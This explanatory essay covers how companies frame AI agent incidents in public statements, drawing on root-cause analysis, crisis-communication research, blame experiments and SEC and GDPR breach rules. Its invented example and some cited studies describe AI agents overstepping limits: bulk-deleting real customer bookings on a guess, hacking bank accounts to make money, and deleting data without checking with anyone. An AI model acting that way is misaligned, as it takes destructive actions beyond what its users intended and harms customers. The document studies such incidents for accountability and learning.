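# How companies describe AI agent incidents in public, and what others can learn from the accounts

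## What an agent incident is and how to read a statement about one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, changing files or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Most current agents combine a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and carries out the actions it selects. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user sets the goal, while the agent works out the means and can change them along the way. The user may therefore not know what the agent is about to do.

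An agent incident is an event in which an agent's actions directly or indirectly cause harm or unauthorised access. An agent might delete a company's records, publish private data, or get into a computer system that its user had no right to enter. The first public account often comes from the company that built or ran the agent. That company usually knows more than outsiders do, but it also wants to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits, so it may leave out causes that other users of agents would want to know. A reader needs to decide what counts as a cause and as learning before judging whether companies do this and whether it slows learning elsewhere.

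### An invented example

A small travel agency runs its bookings on a software product with a built-in agent. After a training day, an employee asks the agent to clear out the practice bookings. Nobody has labelled them, so the agent deletes all 600 bookings with no recorded payment. Of these, 140 belong to real customers paying by bank transfer. The product normally asks for confirmation before a large deletion, but the agency's manager switched that step off during a busy week. No alarm goes off, and the newest backup is six days old. Two months earlier, a security tester had warned the software vendor that the agent could delete bookings in bulk based on a guess.

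If the employee had spotted a familiar name and stopped the job in time, this would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Researchers disagree about whether near misses are incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts them. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the intergovernmental body OECD, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm and classes near misses under "AI hazard". Its broad definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to an organisation's reputation and harm from misuse, so the travel agency's loss would qualify. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also requires harm, direct or indirect. A definition that also counts unauthorised access would include break-ins where nobody has yet shown any damage.

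The numbers depend heavily on the definition of an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events and found that a real party had suffered a real consequence in 184 of them, or 38%. Most of the others were weaknesses that someone had demonstrated or reported without any documented harm. The researchers, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn that the 38% reflects what people choose to publish and is a poor measure of how risky agents are. The registry does show that harm can occur without an attacker. In 92 records nobody had tried to trick or hijack the system, and 87 of those ended in real harm, though some concern physical machines.

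### Why one cause is rarely enough

"The agent deleted the bookings" is true but explains very little. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. The causes closest to the harm are what they call cognitive errors: the agent fails to notice something, misreads it, chooses badly or carries out the action incorrectly. (The term describes visible behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.) These errors arise from system factors, such as training data, the developer's standing instructions and the surrounding software, and from contextual factors, such as a vague request, bad information or more tool access than the task needs. In the travel agency's case, the agent misread which bookings were practice ones. But the request was vague, the bookings had no labels, and the vendor had allowed the agent to delete hundreds of them at once.

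The chain also includes people and their checks. One practitioner surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described work that stalled because the software never triggered the next step after a human approval point. The same respondent also described checks that the software failed to enforce. An account of a single agent incident may therefore have to cover the model's behaviour, the agent's permissions, the surrounding software, the monitoring and the human decisions.

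Some of these conditions are root causes and others are contributing factors. A root cause is a condition without which the incident would probably not have happened and whose removal would prevent similar ones. An incident may have several. A contributing factor made the incident more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) gives a simple test: if someone had corrected this condition, would the bad outcome still have happened? With the confirmation step switched on, the employee would probably have seen real customers' names and stopped, so its absence counts as a root cause. The agent's ability to delete in bulk does too. A newer backup would not have stopped the deletion, so the old one was a contributing factor.

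But the answer depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "140 customers lost their bookings for good", a fresh backup would have prevented most of the loss, so the old backup becomes a root cause. This is presumably why NASA's method begins by defining the undesired outcome clearly. A company that describes the harm narrowly has already excluded some causes, perhaps without noticing.

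The same NASA training material uses a blown fuse to show what happens when an analyst stops too early. Replacing the fuse brings the lights back, but they stay on only if the shorted wire is repaired too. But if the wiring failed because there was no money for maintenance, other circuits will fail in the same way. NASA wants analysts to keep asking "why" until they reach organisational factors or run out of data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, recommends a similarly deep analysis, including of what the screen design led the user to believe the agent could do. For the travel agency, that means asking why one hurried manager could switch off a safeguard for everyone, and whether the product made clear what the switch did.

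Some safety specialists would drop the phrase "root cause". *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends looking for "contributing factors" because failures in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. The airline pilots' federation IFALPA objects even to the word "cause" in accident reports, because readers confuse it with liability. But some states worry that if investigators name no cause, other interested parties will supply their own, possibly a wrong one, according to a working paper for a 2008 meeting of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the Belfer Center report's "contributing factors" include conditions whose correction alone might have prevented the outcome, and NASA would call those causes. Neither side expects to find just one, so a statement that gives a single cause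 is probably incomplete, even when that cause is real.

### Who holds the evidence

Even a company that wants to disclose everything about an incident might be unable to. Reed and colleagues argue that no single actor in the chain from model developer to user has a complete picture. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, and users know what they want from the agent but may never hear of those weaknesses. Commercial secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared, and some risks appear only when the parts are combined, so nobody knows of them beforehand. The evidence about the travel agency's lost bookings would probably be spread across five places.

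| Party | Evidence it is likely to hold | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which trained the language model | Training records, known weaknesses, changes between versions | How the agency had set up the product |
| Product vendor, which sells the booking software | The agent's logs, its instructions and default permissions, the tester's warning | How the developer trained the model |
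| Cloud host, which runs the servers | Server and access logs, backups | Why the agent chose those bookings |
| Customer, here the travel agency | The original request, the settings it changed, the harm to its clients | Weaknesses that the developer or vendor already knew about |
| Tester, who probed the product earlier | Test results, the warning and its date | What happened on the live system |

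The division is rarely this neat. Ezell and colleagues note that users often have the details of permissions and account settings, while developers and the companies that deploy agents have most of what an investigator would need, such as activity logs and system documentation. They also note that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings. The travel agency's clients, who bear much of the harm, have almost none of this information.

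A company that quotes its agent's "confession" has not yet established the cause of an incident. If someone asks an agent why it deleted the bookings, it will produce a fluent answer, perhaps with an apology, but Reed and colleagues caution that such an explanation has no necessary connection with the truth. Reasoning the agent wrote at the time is better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues point out that it does not always match the process that led to the action.

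### Public statements and confidential reports

Disclosure means telling the public or the people affected about an incident. An incident report is a structured account sent to a regulator or other reporting body, and it may stay confidential. Under the EU AI Act, for example, reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems go to market surveillance authorities and not to the public (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). So a company whose public statement gives little detail may have told a regulator more, but other organisations must wait for the authority to pass something on.

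The two kinds of account can also serve different purposes. Wei and Heim distinguish safety learning, which helps others avoid a similar incident, from accountability, which holds someone responsible. They found that reporting systems rarely achieve both, since a company that expects a fine has a reason to stay quiet. Companies face a similar conflict when they write a public statement, because customers, courts and engineers at other firms may all read it.

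### Defensive framing

Framing is the choice of which actor, cause, scope and comparison an account puts forward. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular causal explanation, judgement or remedy. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters said that a programme would save 200 people, 72% of participants chose it, but when they said, just as accurately, that 400 would die under it, 22% did.

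Defensive framing makes the speaker look less responsible, whether or not the statements are true. The booking vendor might announce that "a customer had disabled the safeguard against accidental deletion". The agency might tell its clients that "an AI system wiped our bookings". Both statements are accurate, and both direct attention away from the speaker.

Sometimes the defensive statement is also the best one. Suppose the employee had asked the agent to delete every unpaid booking, and had then read through a list of 600 names and clicked "yes". "User error" would be a fair description of what went wrong, and a vendor that vaguely shared the blame would leave readers worse informed. Defensive framing also doesn't prove that a vendor meant to mislead. Entman observes that people make framing choices unconsciously as well as consciously, and that a frame in a text may not influence its readers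 at all. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a statement's defensiveness until someone compares the statement with other evidence.

### Five questions for any statement

1. Who or what does the company name as the cause? It may be the model, a setting, a customer, a supplier or an attacker. "Bookings were deleted" names nobody. The remedy is worth checking against the diagnosis: if the vendor blames the customer and then quietly removes the agent's power to delete in bulk, the repair is better evidence of what the vendor believes.

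2. Which causes does it leave out? Entman writes that most frames are "defined by what they omit as well as include". A reader can go through model behaviour, permissions, surrounding software, monitoring and human decisions and see which are missing. A gap shows only that the public does not know. Kumar and colleagues handle silence this way in their registry, and they had to do so often: in 390 of their 487 records, the sources did not reveal how safeguards had performed.

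3. What prompted the statement, and how late was it? A company may speak unasked, or only after a customer, a journalist or a regulator has forced the matter. The useful dates are those of the incident, its discovery and the statement. An account written within hours deserves some patience over gaps. One that comes two months later, after a newspaper story, deserves less.

4. What did the company later correct? Corrections reveal what the first version lacked, but they are also what an honest investigation produces. NASA lets analysts call a cause "probable" when the evidence favours it without proving it. A company that used such a word at the start and then changed its mind has done nothing wrong. If it stated a guess as fact, the correction counts against it.

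5. Could another organisation act on it? "We have strengthened our safeguards" gives a hotel with a similar agent nothing to do. "The agent could delete bookings in bulk, and any manager could switch off the confirmation step" gives it two settings to check that afternoon.

For the fifth question, learning means that another organisation checks, changes or stops something because of the account. Reading the statement or agreeing with it is not enough. This definition is less demanding than the one in *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from ESReDA, a European association of safety and reliability specialists. Under those guidelines, learning is ineffective unless every step is complete, from reporting and analysis through planning and making corrections to monitoring whether the corrections work. Few outsiders could observe all of those steps in another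 company.

ESReDA also distinguishes "single-loop" learning, which fixes the particular situation, from "double-loop" learning, which questions the assumptions behind it. A second travel agency that reads about the lost bookings and turns its confirmation step back on has done single-loop learning. If it also asks why an agent should delete customer records at all, it has begun double-loop learning. The second agency probably won't announce either change, so seeing no sign of learning is weak evidence that nobody learned. It is easier to tell whether an account contained enough for anyone to learn from.

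## Why companies frame incidents defensively: theory and experiments

Researchers who study crisis communication explain defensive framing as a way for companies to protect their reputations. People who hear bad news look for someone to blame, and a company can influence whom they blame. Most of this research is advice to companies, so it describes what a company would do to protect its reputation but does not prove that any particular company did so.

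### Advice on protecting a reputation

Benoit (1997) argues in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* that an event threatens a company's image only if people hold the company responsible and find the act offensive. What people believe matters more to the company's image than what happened. A company can try to change either belief, and Benoit sorts the possible responses into five groups. The table applies these groups to the invented booking vendor whose agent deleted 600 bookings, 140 of them real.

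| Response | How it works | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Rejects the charge or moves the blame to someone else | "A customer had switched off the confirmation step." |
| Evading responsibility | Pleads provocation, lack of information or control, accident or good intentions | "We had no way of knowing which bookings were real." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Makes the harm look smaller or the company look better, attacks the accuser, or offers compensation | "Over three-quarters of the deleted bookings were practice entries." |
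| Corrective action | Repairs the damage or promises to prevent a repeat | "The agent can no longer delete more than ten bookings at once." |
| Mortification | Admits fault and asks for forgiveness | "A tester warned us and we did nothing. We are sorry." |

All five sentences could be true, and their tone is a poor guide to their usefulness. Another company could learn more from the denial than from a bare "we are sorry".

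Benoit writes that a company at fault should probably admit it immediately, because a false denial destroys credibility if the truth comes out. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Exxon's chairman praised the company's clean-up as quick and competent, but newspaper reports contradicted him. Benoit concedes, however, that an apology may invite lawsuits, and that a company must decide whether its image or its legal position matters more.

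The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to predict when each kind of response works. It builds on attribution theory, a psychological account of how people look for the causes of unexpected bad events and become angry with whoever they hold responsible. Coombs groups crises by how much responsibility the public assigns to the organisation. People assign very little for natural disasters, product tampering and false rumours, and only a little more for accidents caused by technical faults. They assign a lot for misconduct and for accidents caused by human error. Any of these crises does more damage if the organisation has had a similar one before or has a record of treating people badly.

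The recommended response depends on the threat. Denial suits false rumours. Excuses and attempts to put the harm in proportion suit accidents, if the company has a clean record and solid evidence. Apology and compensation are for the most serious threats. Coombs says that before defending itself, an organisation should tell people how to protect themselves, express concern and explain what it is correcting. He also warns against excessive contrition. In experiments on accidents, a full apology protected reputation no better than an excuse with this basic information. An overly generous response can also make people suspect that the event was worse than they thought.

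Under this theory, a company gains by describing an agent incident as a technical fault and loses by describing it as an employee's mistake. Many agent incidents involve both, so the company can emphasise the technical fault without writing anything false.

### Who pays for a candid account

A candid account can also increase what a company has to pay in a lawsuit. Fear of lawsuits may even limit what investigators write down, a problem that people who handle cyber attacks have described in interviews. The company alone bears these consequences, while others get most of the benefit of its candor.

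Suppose a full account would cost the booking vendor $200,000 in legal fees and lost customers, and would save each of 50 unrelated businesses $10,000. Those businesses would save $500,000 in total, but the vendor would receive none of it and so has no financial reason to write the account. Economists call information like this a public good. One business can use it without leaving less for others, and the vendor cannot stop its rivals from reading it once it is published, so companies left to themselves will tend to supply too little.

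Disclosure may earn the vendor a reputation for honesty, and the vendor may hope that other companies will be equally open. It also has a reason to warn its own customers, because their next loss would be its problem too, but it can do that privately, which helps nobody else. The argument is most useful for predicting which details companies will leave out. Once the vendor has fixed the problem, revealing that the agent could delete bookings in bulk does it little harm, but revealing that a tester had reported the flaw two months earlier does much more. Yet other companies might learn more from the ignored warning, since they may have unread warnings of their own.

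### What a single culprit hides

Safety researchers such as Sidney Dekker and Nancy Leveson think naming one culprit does damage even when the culprit is real. *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) treats human error as a symptom of deeper trouble in an organisation. Investigators find human error so often partly because it is easy to prove. With hindsight, anyone can compare a worker's actions with the procedure and spot the missed step, but that doesn't explain why the worker missed it. Problems in a system are harder to identify because each part may be working as designed, and the danger comes from how the parts interact. The booking agent deleted only what its permissions allowed, and the manager used a switch that the product offered. Blame also leads workers to stop reporting mistakes for fear of punishment, so their managers learn of a problem only after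 someone is hurt.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats the same problem as one of control. An analyst asks which limits on the system's behaviour should have held, who or what should have enforced them, and why the enforcement failed. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists STAMP among the leading systems methods but predicts that advanced automation will expose further flaws in current approaches. Investigators using any of these methods must keep investigating after they find a careless person, but they don't have to excuse that person.

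When an automated system fails, the person nearest to the machine often gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A person in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

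The operators made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running. News coverage, based on press releases from the managers, the state governor's office and the nuclear regulator, concentrated on operator error. One Associated Press story mentioned only at its end that the design of the control room made the plant hard to understand, which was the detail anyone running a similar plant would have needed most.

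Elish draws on a few famous accidents, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. With an AI agent, the crumple zone would most obviously be the employee who clicked "approve" or the manager who switched off a confirmation step.

### One accident, three reports

Heraghty and colleagues tested whether different reports of the same accident lead readers to propose different remedies. In the accident, a fitter on a London construction site knocked a heavy tool off a scaffold. It fell 16 metres and hurt nobody. The researchers gave 93 construction company employees, including engineers, managers and safety advisers, one of three reports at random. The first was the real report with names removed, which focused on the workers' mistakes. The second described the strengths and weaknesses of the briefing, staff, equipment, workplace and task. The third told each person's story in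 their own words, along with the constraints they had faced. The researchers asked every reader for three corrective actions.

| Report | Share of actions aimed at individuals' errors | Actions proposing punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Original, focused on errors | 27.6% | 4 |
| Focused on the system | 8% | 0 |
| Several people's accounts | 5.2% | 0 |

One reader of the original report recommended sacking the crew immediately. A reader of the third report instead noticed that both workers expected the company to use their risk-assessment forms against them if anything went wrong, which is a condition a company can change.

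The differences are large, but the reports differed in content as well as style. The second and third contained background facts that the first left out. Heraghty, who worked for one of the participating companies, wrote both. The statistical test also counted nearly 300 recommendations as separate observations, although each reader had supplied about three. The experiment is therefore better evidence that fuller accounts change the remedies readers recommend than it is evidence that wording changes them.

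Even among readers of the original report, more than 70% of the recommendations concerned the system. That report mentioned that the right wrench had been unavailable for commercial reasons, and one reader worked out that with it there would have been no second tool to drop. People who know the work can apparently find a correctable condition in a report that blames individuals, if the report includes the facts.

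These participants are more like the people who act on incident reports than the participants in any of the experiments below, most of whom were members of the public taking paid online surveys. But they were filling in a form about someone else's site, with no budget to divide or manager to persuade, and nobody checked whether their recommendations would have worked. An engineer deciding what to fix after an agent incident can also inspect logs, question the vendor and try to reproduce the failure. The survey experiments are better evidence of the blame a company can expect than of what engineers learn.

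### Blaming the algorithm

A company might hope that the public will forgive a machine's mistake more readily than an employee's, and Srinivasan and Abi (2021) found in *When Algorithms Fail* that it often does. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment firm, and some of them learned that an error had lost its customers money. Those who read that an algorithm had made the error rated the firm 4.55 on average, compared with 3.63 among those who read that a financial manager had made it, a gap of about half a standard deviation. When there was no error, ratings hardly differed between the algorithm and the manager. The gap was about half as large when 251 people read about a real recall of Fiat Chrysler cars. Participants considered the algorithm less capable of intending and acting, so they held it less responsible for the harm and judged the brand less harshly.

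Companies were rated higher when an algorithm made the error than when a person did, but this advantage disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. In an experiment with 372 people, an investment firm was rated 4.25 after an error by an ordinary algorithm, 3.74 when the algorithm was called Charles and 3.63 when a human manager made the error. Among 310 people who read about offensive posts on Twitter, the company was rated 4.76 if an ordinary algorithm had chosen the posts, 4.21 if the algorithm used machine learning and 4.20 if employees had chosen them. The advantage also disappeared in tasks that call for personal judgement.

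Most current AI agents use machine learning, hold conversations and make judgements, and some have human names. If these results carry over, blaming an agent may protect a company no better than blaming an employee. But Srinivasan and Abi tested these features one at a time, before chatbots based on language models became common, so the combined effect of the features in current agents is unknown.

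The research has also produced advice on framing. In *Sorry, Siri*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, Srinivasan recommends that companies highlight technological supervision of their algorithms, which study participants preferred as a way to prevent future errors. If humans supervise the algorithms, "it may be wiser to not publicize it". This may be good marketing, but another company trying to prevent the same failure would want to know who supervised the system and how.

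More recent experiments concern AI systems that choose their own methods. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about an AI that hacked into bank accounts after a user asked it to make money. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied the request. When the user explicitly told the AI to hack the accounts, participants rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI chose the method, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. They hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal.

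In another version, the researchers added the AI's developer to the story. Participants rated the developer as an important cause, and adding it lowered their rating of the user but not of the AI. A company can therefore influence blame by omitting the user's exact request or the developer's role, since both facts changed participants' judgements.

Blame placed on an AI system has to go somewhere else in court, because the system cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault in two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI deleting business data. Of the 190 whose answers passed an attention check in both cases, 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault. The researchers then ruled the AI out and asked everyone to divide the fault again. One juror's answers show what could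 happen:

| Division of fault (%) | Victim | Company running the AI | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first answer | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

This juror moved the AI's whole share, and some of the company's, to the victim and the user. In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Proportional growth in the remaining shares explains many of these cases, but in 27% the victim or user received more than proportional growth would give them. The researchers compare the effect to Elish's moral crumple zone.

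One participant in the data-loss case gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting files without checking with anyone, and gave the company none because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A company would benefit from that judgment. But Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some participants may have changed their answers only because they reconsidered. The study also did not vary how the company described the event.

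### "Rogue AI" wording

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a common argument against describing AI in human terms. Talk of a self-driving car's "poor judgment" draws attention away from the people who built and operated it. Calls to delete a "rogue" chatbot do the same by treating the machine as the wrongdoer.

The best direct test of such wording found little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 people, 718 of whom read articles about language models or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like wording. Where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various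 harms. For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of the wording on responsibility, and on almost everything else the researchers measured. For language models alone, the results on the user's and the AI's responsibility were inconclusive.

Articles could change participants' minds on some questions. After another 97 people read about catastrophic dangers from AI, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but their views on the responsibility of users and developers barely changed.

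Hou and colleagues used neutral explanatory articles that didn't describe an incident, and a single reading may not capture the effect of years of headlines. Srinivasan and Abi did put a human name, "Charles", into a story about a failure, but it damaged the brand, the opposite of what a company would want from humanising its software. None of these experiments compared "a rogue AI deleted the data" with "our software deleted the data" in an otherwise identical account, so claims that the phrase "rogue AI" itself shields companies go beyond the evidence. The phrase would be more worrying if it replaced a description of the agent's permissions.

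### Apologising and speaking first

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which of Benoit's five responses works best. *Prescribing versus describing* compares all five in a single crisis over a harmful product and finds that reducing offensiveness protected the company's reputation better than the other four, including apology and corrective action. *No Excuses*, by Bagley, Stein and colleagues, makes an empirical case for apology and corrective action instead. A company's advisers could find support for either approach, and neither study measures whether another company could learn from the statement.

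Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when a company breaks its own bad news before a journalist or critic does. Experiments since the 1990s, first with mock juries and later with companies in crisis, have generally found that this makes the speaker more credible. The added credibility gives companies a selfish reason to disclose early, which partly offsets the public-good problem. But a company can steal thunder by announcing an incident without giving its cause. Speaking first also lets the company frame the incident before anyone else does, which is why Coombs advises managers to get their side of the story to the news media.

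### When caution is accurate

A company that names no cause in its first statement may be right not to. Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Later investigations complicated that explanation, but popular accounts repeated it for decades. Saying that the causes were still unknown would have been more accurate, though it would have sounded evasive.

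A denial can also be accurate. When people died from poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, its makers denied responsibility and blamed an unknown outsider. Benoit treats this as a legitimate defence by a company that had done nothing wrong. Although the makers blamed someone else, they also introduced tamper-resistant packaging, a remedy that other manufacturers could copy.

Caution is more convincing when a company applies it to everyone. If the booking vendor says it cannot discuss its agent's permissions during the investigation but already blames the customer, it is being cautious only about itself. Some facts also need little investigation. The vendor could check within an hour whether its agent was able to delete bookings in bulk, and publish the answer while admitting that it did not yet know why the agent had chosen those 600.

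## What data breach law requires companies to say

The law may require a company to give a candid account of an incident even when the company has nothing to gain from one. Data breach laws are the most widespread source of this duty. California passed the first in the US in 2002, and every state now has one. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to deal with stolen data, before companies used AI agents. As a result, the laws may not require a company to explain what caused an agent incident, or may not cover the incident at all. Newer laws deal specifically with AI, but a company whose agent exposes customer data must follow the older ones too.

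### What investors learn

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted rules on disclosing cyber incidents. Listed companies already had to file a public notice, Form 8-K, after certain major events, and the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form for cybersecurity incidents. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it discovers an incident on a Monday and decides on the Monday two weeks later that the incident is material, the filing is due that Friday. The company must make the decision "without unreasonable delay", but the rule sets no number of days.

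The filing can be short. Debevoise's *Item 1.05 Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2023), a law firm's comparison of the proposed and final wording, shows that a company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact on the business. The SEC had proposed a more specific list of five points, including whether anyone had stolen or altered data and whether the company had fixed the problem, but dropped it from the final rule. Neither version mentions the incident's cause. "Nature" could include the cause, but only if it would matter to investors. A basic flaw in the company's main product would probably qualify, but an unread warning from a tester might not.

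An instruction attached to the rule also lets companies withhold technical information about their systems, weaknesses and planned response, but only detail that "would impede the registrant's response or remediation of the incident". The exception should therefore lapse once the repair is finished. Companies seldom need it, because the main rule rarely requires that much detail. Amendments rarely require it either. A company that lacks some of the required information must say so and file an amendment within four business days of getting it. But if its engineers work out a month later why the incident happened, and the reason is not material, the company does not have to file an amendment.

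The US Attorney General can postpone a filing for up to 30 days, and then for longer, if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. A company that files late without a postponement faces limited consequences. It keeps its access to a quicker procedure for selling new shares and has some protection from fraud claims over the missing filing, according to the securities lawyer Lynn (2023).

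Companies can also announce incidents that they haven't found to be material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024), an SEC official encouraged them to report these under a different item of the form, such as Item 8.01, which has no list of required contents. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that reported incidents after April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05.

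### Penalties for misleading investors

A company may usually leave out the cause of a breach, but it may not mislead investors. In October 2024 the SEC penalised four technology companies for how they had described the same hacking campaign. In 2020, hackers had planted malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, which gave them a way into the systems of SolarWinds customers, including the four companies. The companies paid nearly $7 million in total, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

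| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What the SEC found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Cyber attacks were a hypothetical risk | It knew of two intrusions in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails | It knew they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | It knew that hackers had got into its systems |
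| Mimecast | $990,000 | An account of the attack that played down its extent | It left out what kind of code the hackers took and how many encrypted credentials they accessed |

Avaya's description shows how defensive framing can become unlawful. The company's statement about the emails may have been accurate, but a reader would have concluded that the hackers saw nothing else. All four cases concerned whether an intrusion had happened or how far it went, and the SEC did not penalise anyone for failing to explain why the hackers had succeeded. The SEC relied on older rules against misleading statements because the companies had published their descriptions before Item 1.05 existed.

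Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They argued that the SEC was second-guessing victims of a crime over details that investors would not have considered important. They also worried that other companies would respond by filling their disclosures with immaterial events. These might annoy investors, but engineers at other companies could find some of the details useful.

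The SEC's case against SolarWinds itself ended without a judgment on how much a company must reveal. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security in October 2023. In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the claims, including those about the Form 8-K that SolarWinds filed two days after learning of the attack. The SEC had objected that the filing described what the flaw "could potentially" allow, even though SolarWinds already knew of attacks on customers. Engelmayer found that the filing, read as a whole, made clear how serious the situation was, and he took into account how early SolarWinds had filed it. The surviving claims concerned a statement about security practices posted on the company's website years before. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the rest of the case for good, adding that this did not necessarily reflect its position on any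 other case.

Financial firms now want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, and several other groups asked for this in their *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a response to the general review of disclosure rules described in Jones Day's *SEC Chairman Atkins Signals Regulation S-K Overhaul* (2026). According to a summary on LexBlog, their main reasons are that companies have to speak before they know enough, investors get less useful information, and lawyers bring class actions over the gaps. The groups add that companies would still disclose material incidents under other rules. Uyeda has suggested a smaller change, to the annual description of how a company manages cyber risk, according to JD Supra's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

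Item 1.05 appears to be unchanged as of December 2026. *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* (Haughey, 2026) listed the SEC's published and planned proposals on 1 September. None of them mentioned Item 1.05, though a planned revision of "disclosure practices" could still affect it. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), is about executives' pay. If the SEC abolished Item 1.05, other companies would be more likely to lose news of incidents than explanations of their causes, because the rule produces few explanations.

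### What European authorities learn

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to unlisted companies, charities and public bodies as well as listed companies. Its breach rules protect the people whose data an organisation holds. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to someone seeing it without authority. According to EU guidance reposted on Issuu, even a temporary loss of access can be a breach, unless it results from planned maintenance.

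The organisation that decides how and why to use the data, called the controller, must notify its national data protection authority. The text on GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* gives the controller 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and requires it to explain any delay. It need not notify if the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. The notification must cover four things:

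- the nature of the breach, with the approximate numbers of people and records where possible
- a contact for further information
- the likely consequences
- what the controller has done or plans to do about it

The controller can send the information in phases if it doesn't have everything yet. As under the SEC's rule, the list does not include the cause, although an authority can ask follow-up questions. *Article 33* also requires the controller to keep a record of every breach, including those too minor to notify, with the facts, the effects and the remedy. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advises including the causes in this record. The clearest expectation in European breach law that an organisation will state a cause therefore applies to an internal record, which an authority sees only if it asks.

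An organisation must notify the people affected only if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*, a lawyer's guide, sets out three levels: the organisation records every breach, reports the risky ones to the authority, and tells individuals about the most serious. The notice must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the remedy in clear and plain language. The organisation can skip the notice if, for example, encryption made the data unreadable to outsiders.

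Breaking these rules can cost up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities sometimes punish incomplete accounts. In December 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach of Facebook accounts. Of that, €8 million was for leaving required information out of the notification and €3 million was for poor internal records. Nearly all the rest was for the way Meta had designed the product, so a company with a serious design flaw might still hope to gain by saying little about it.

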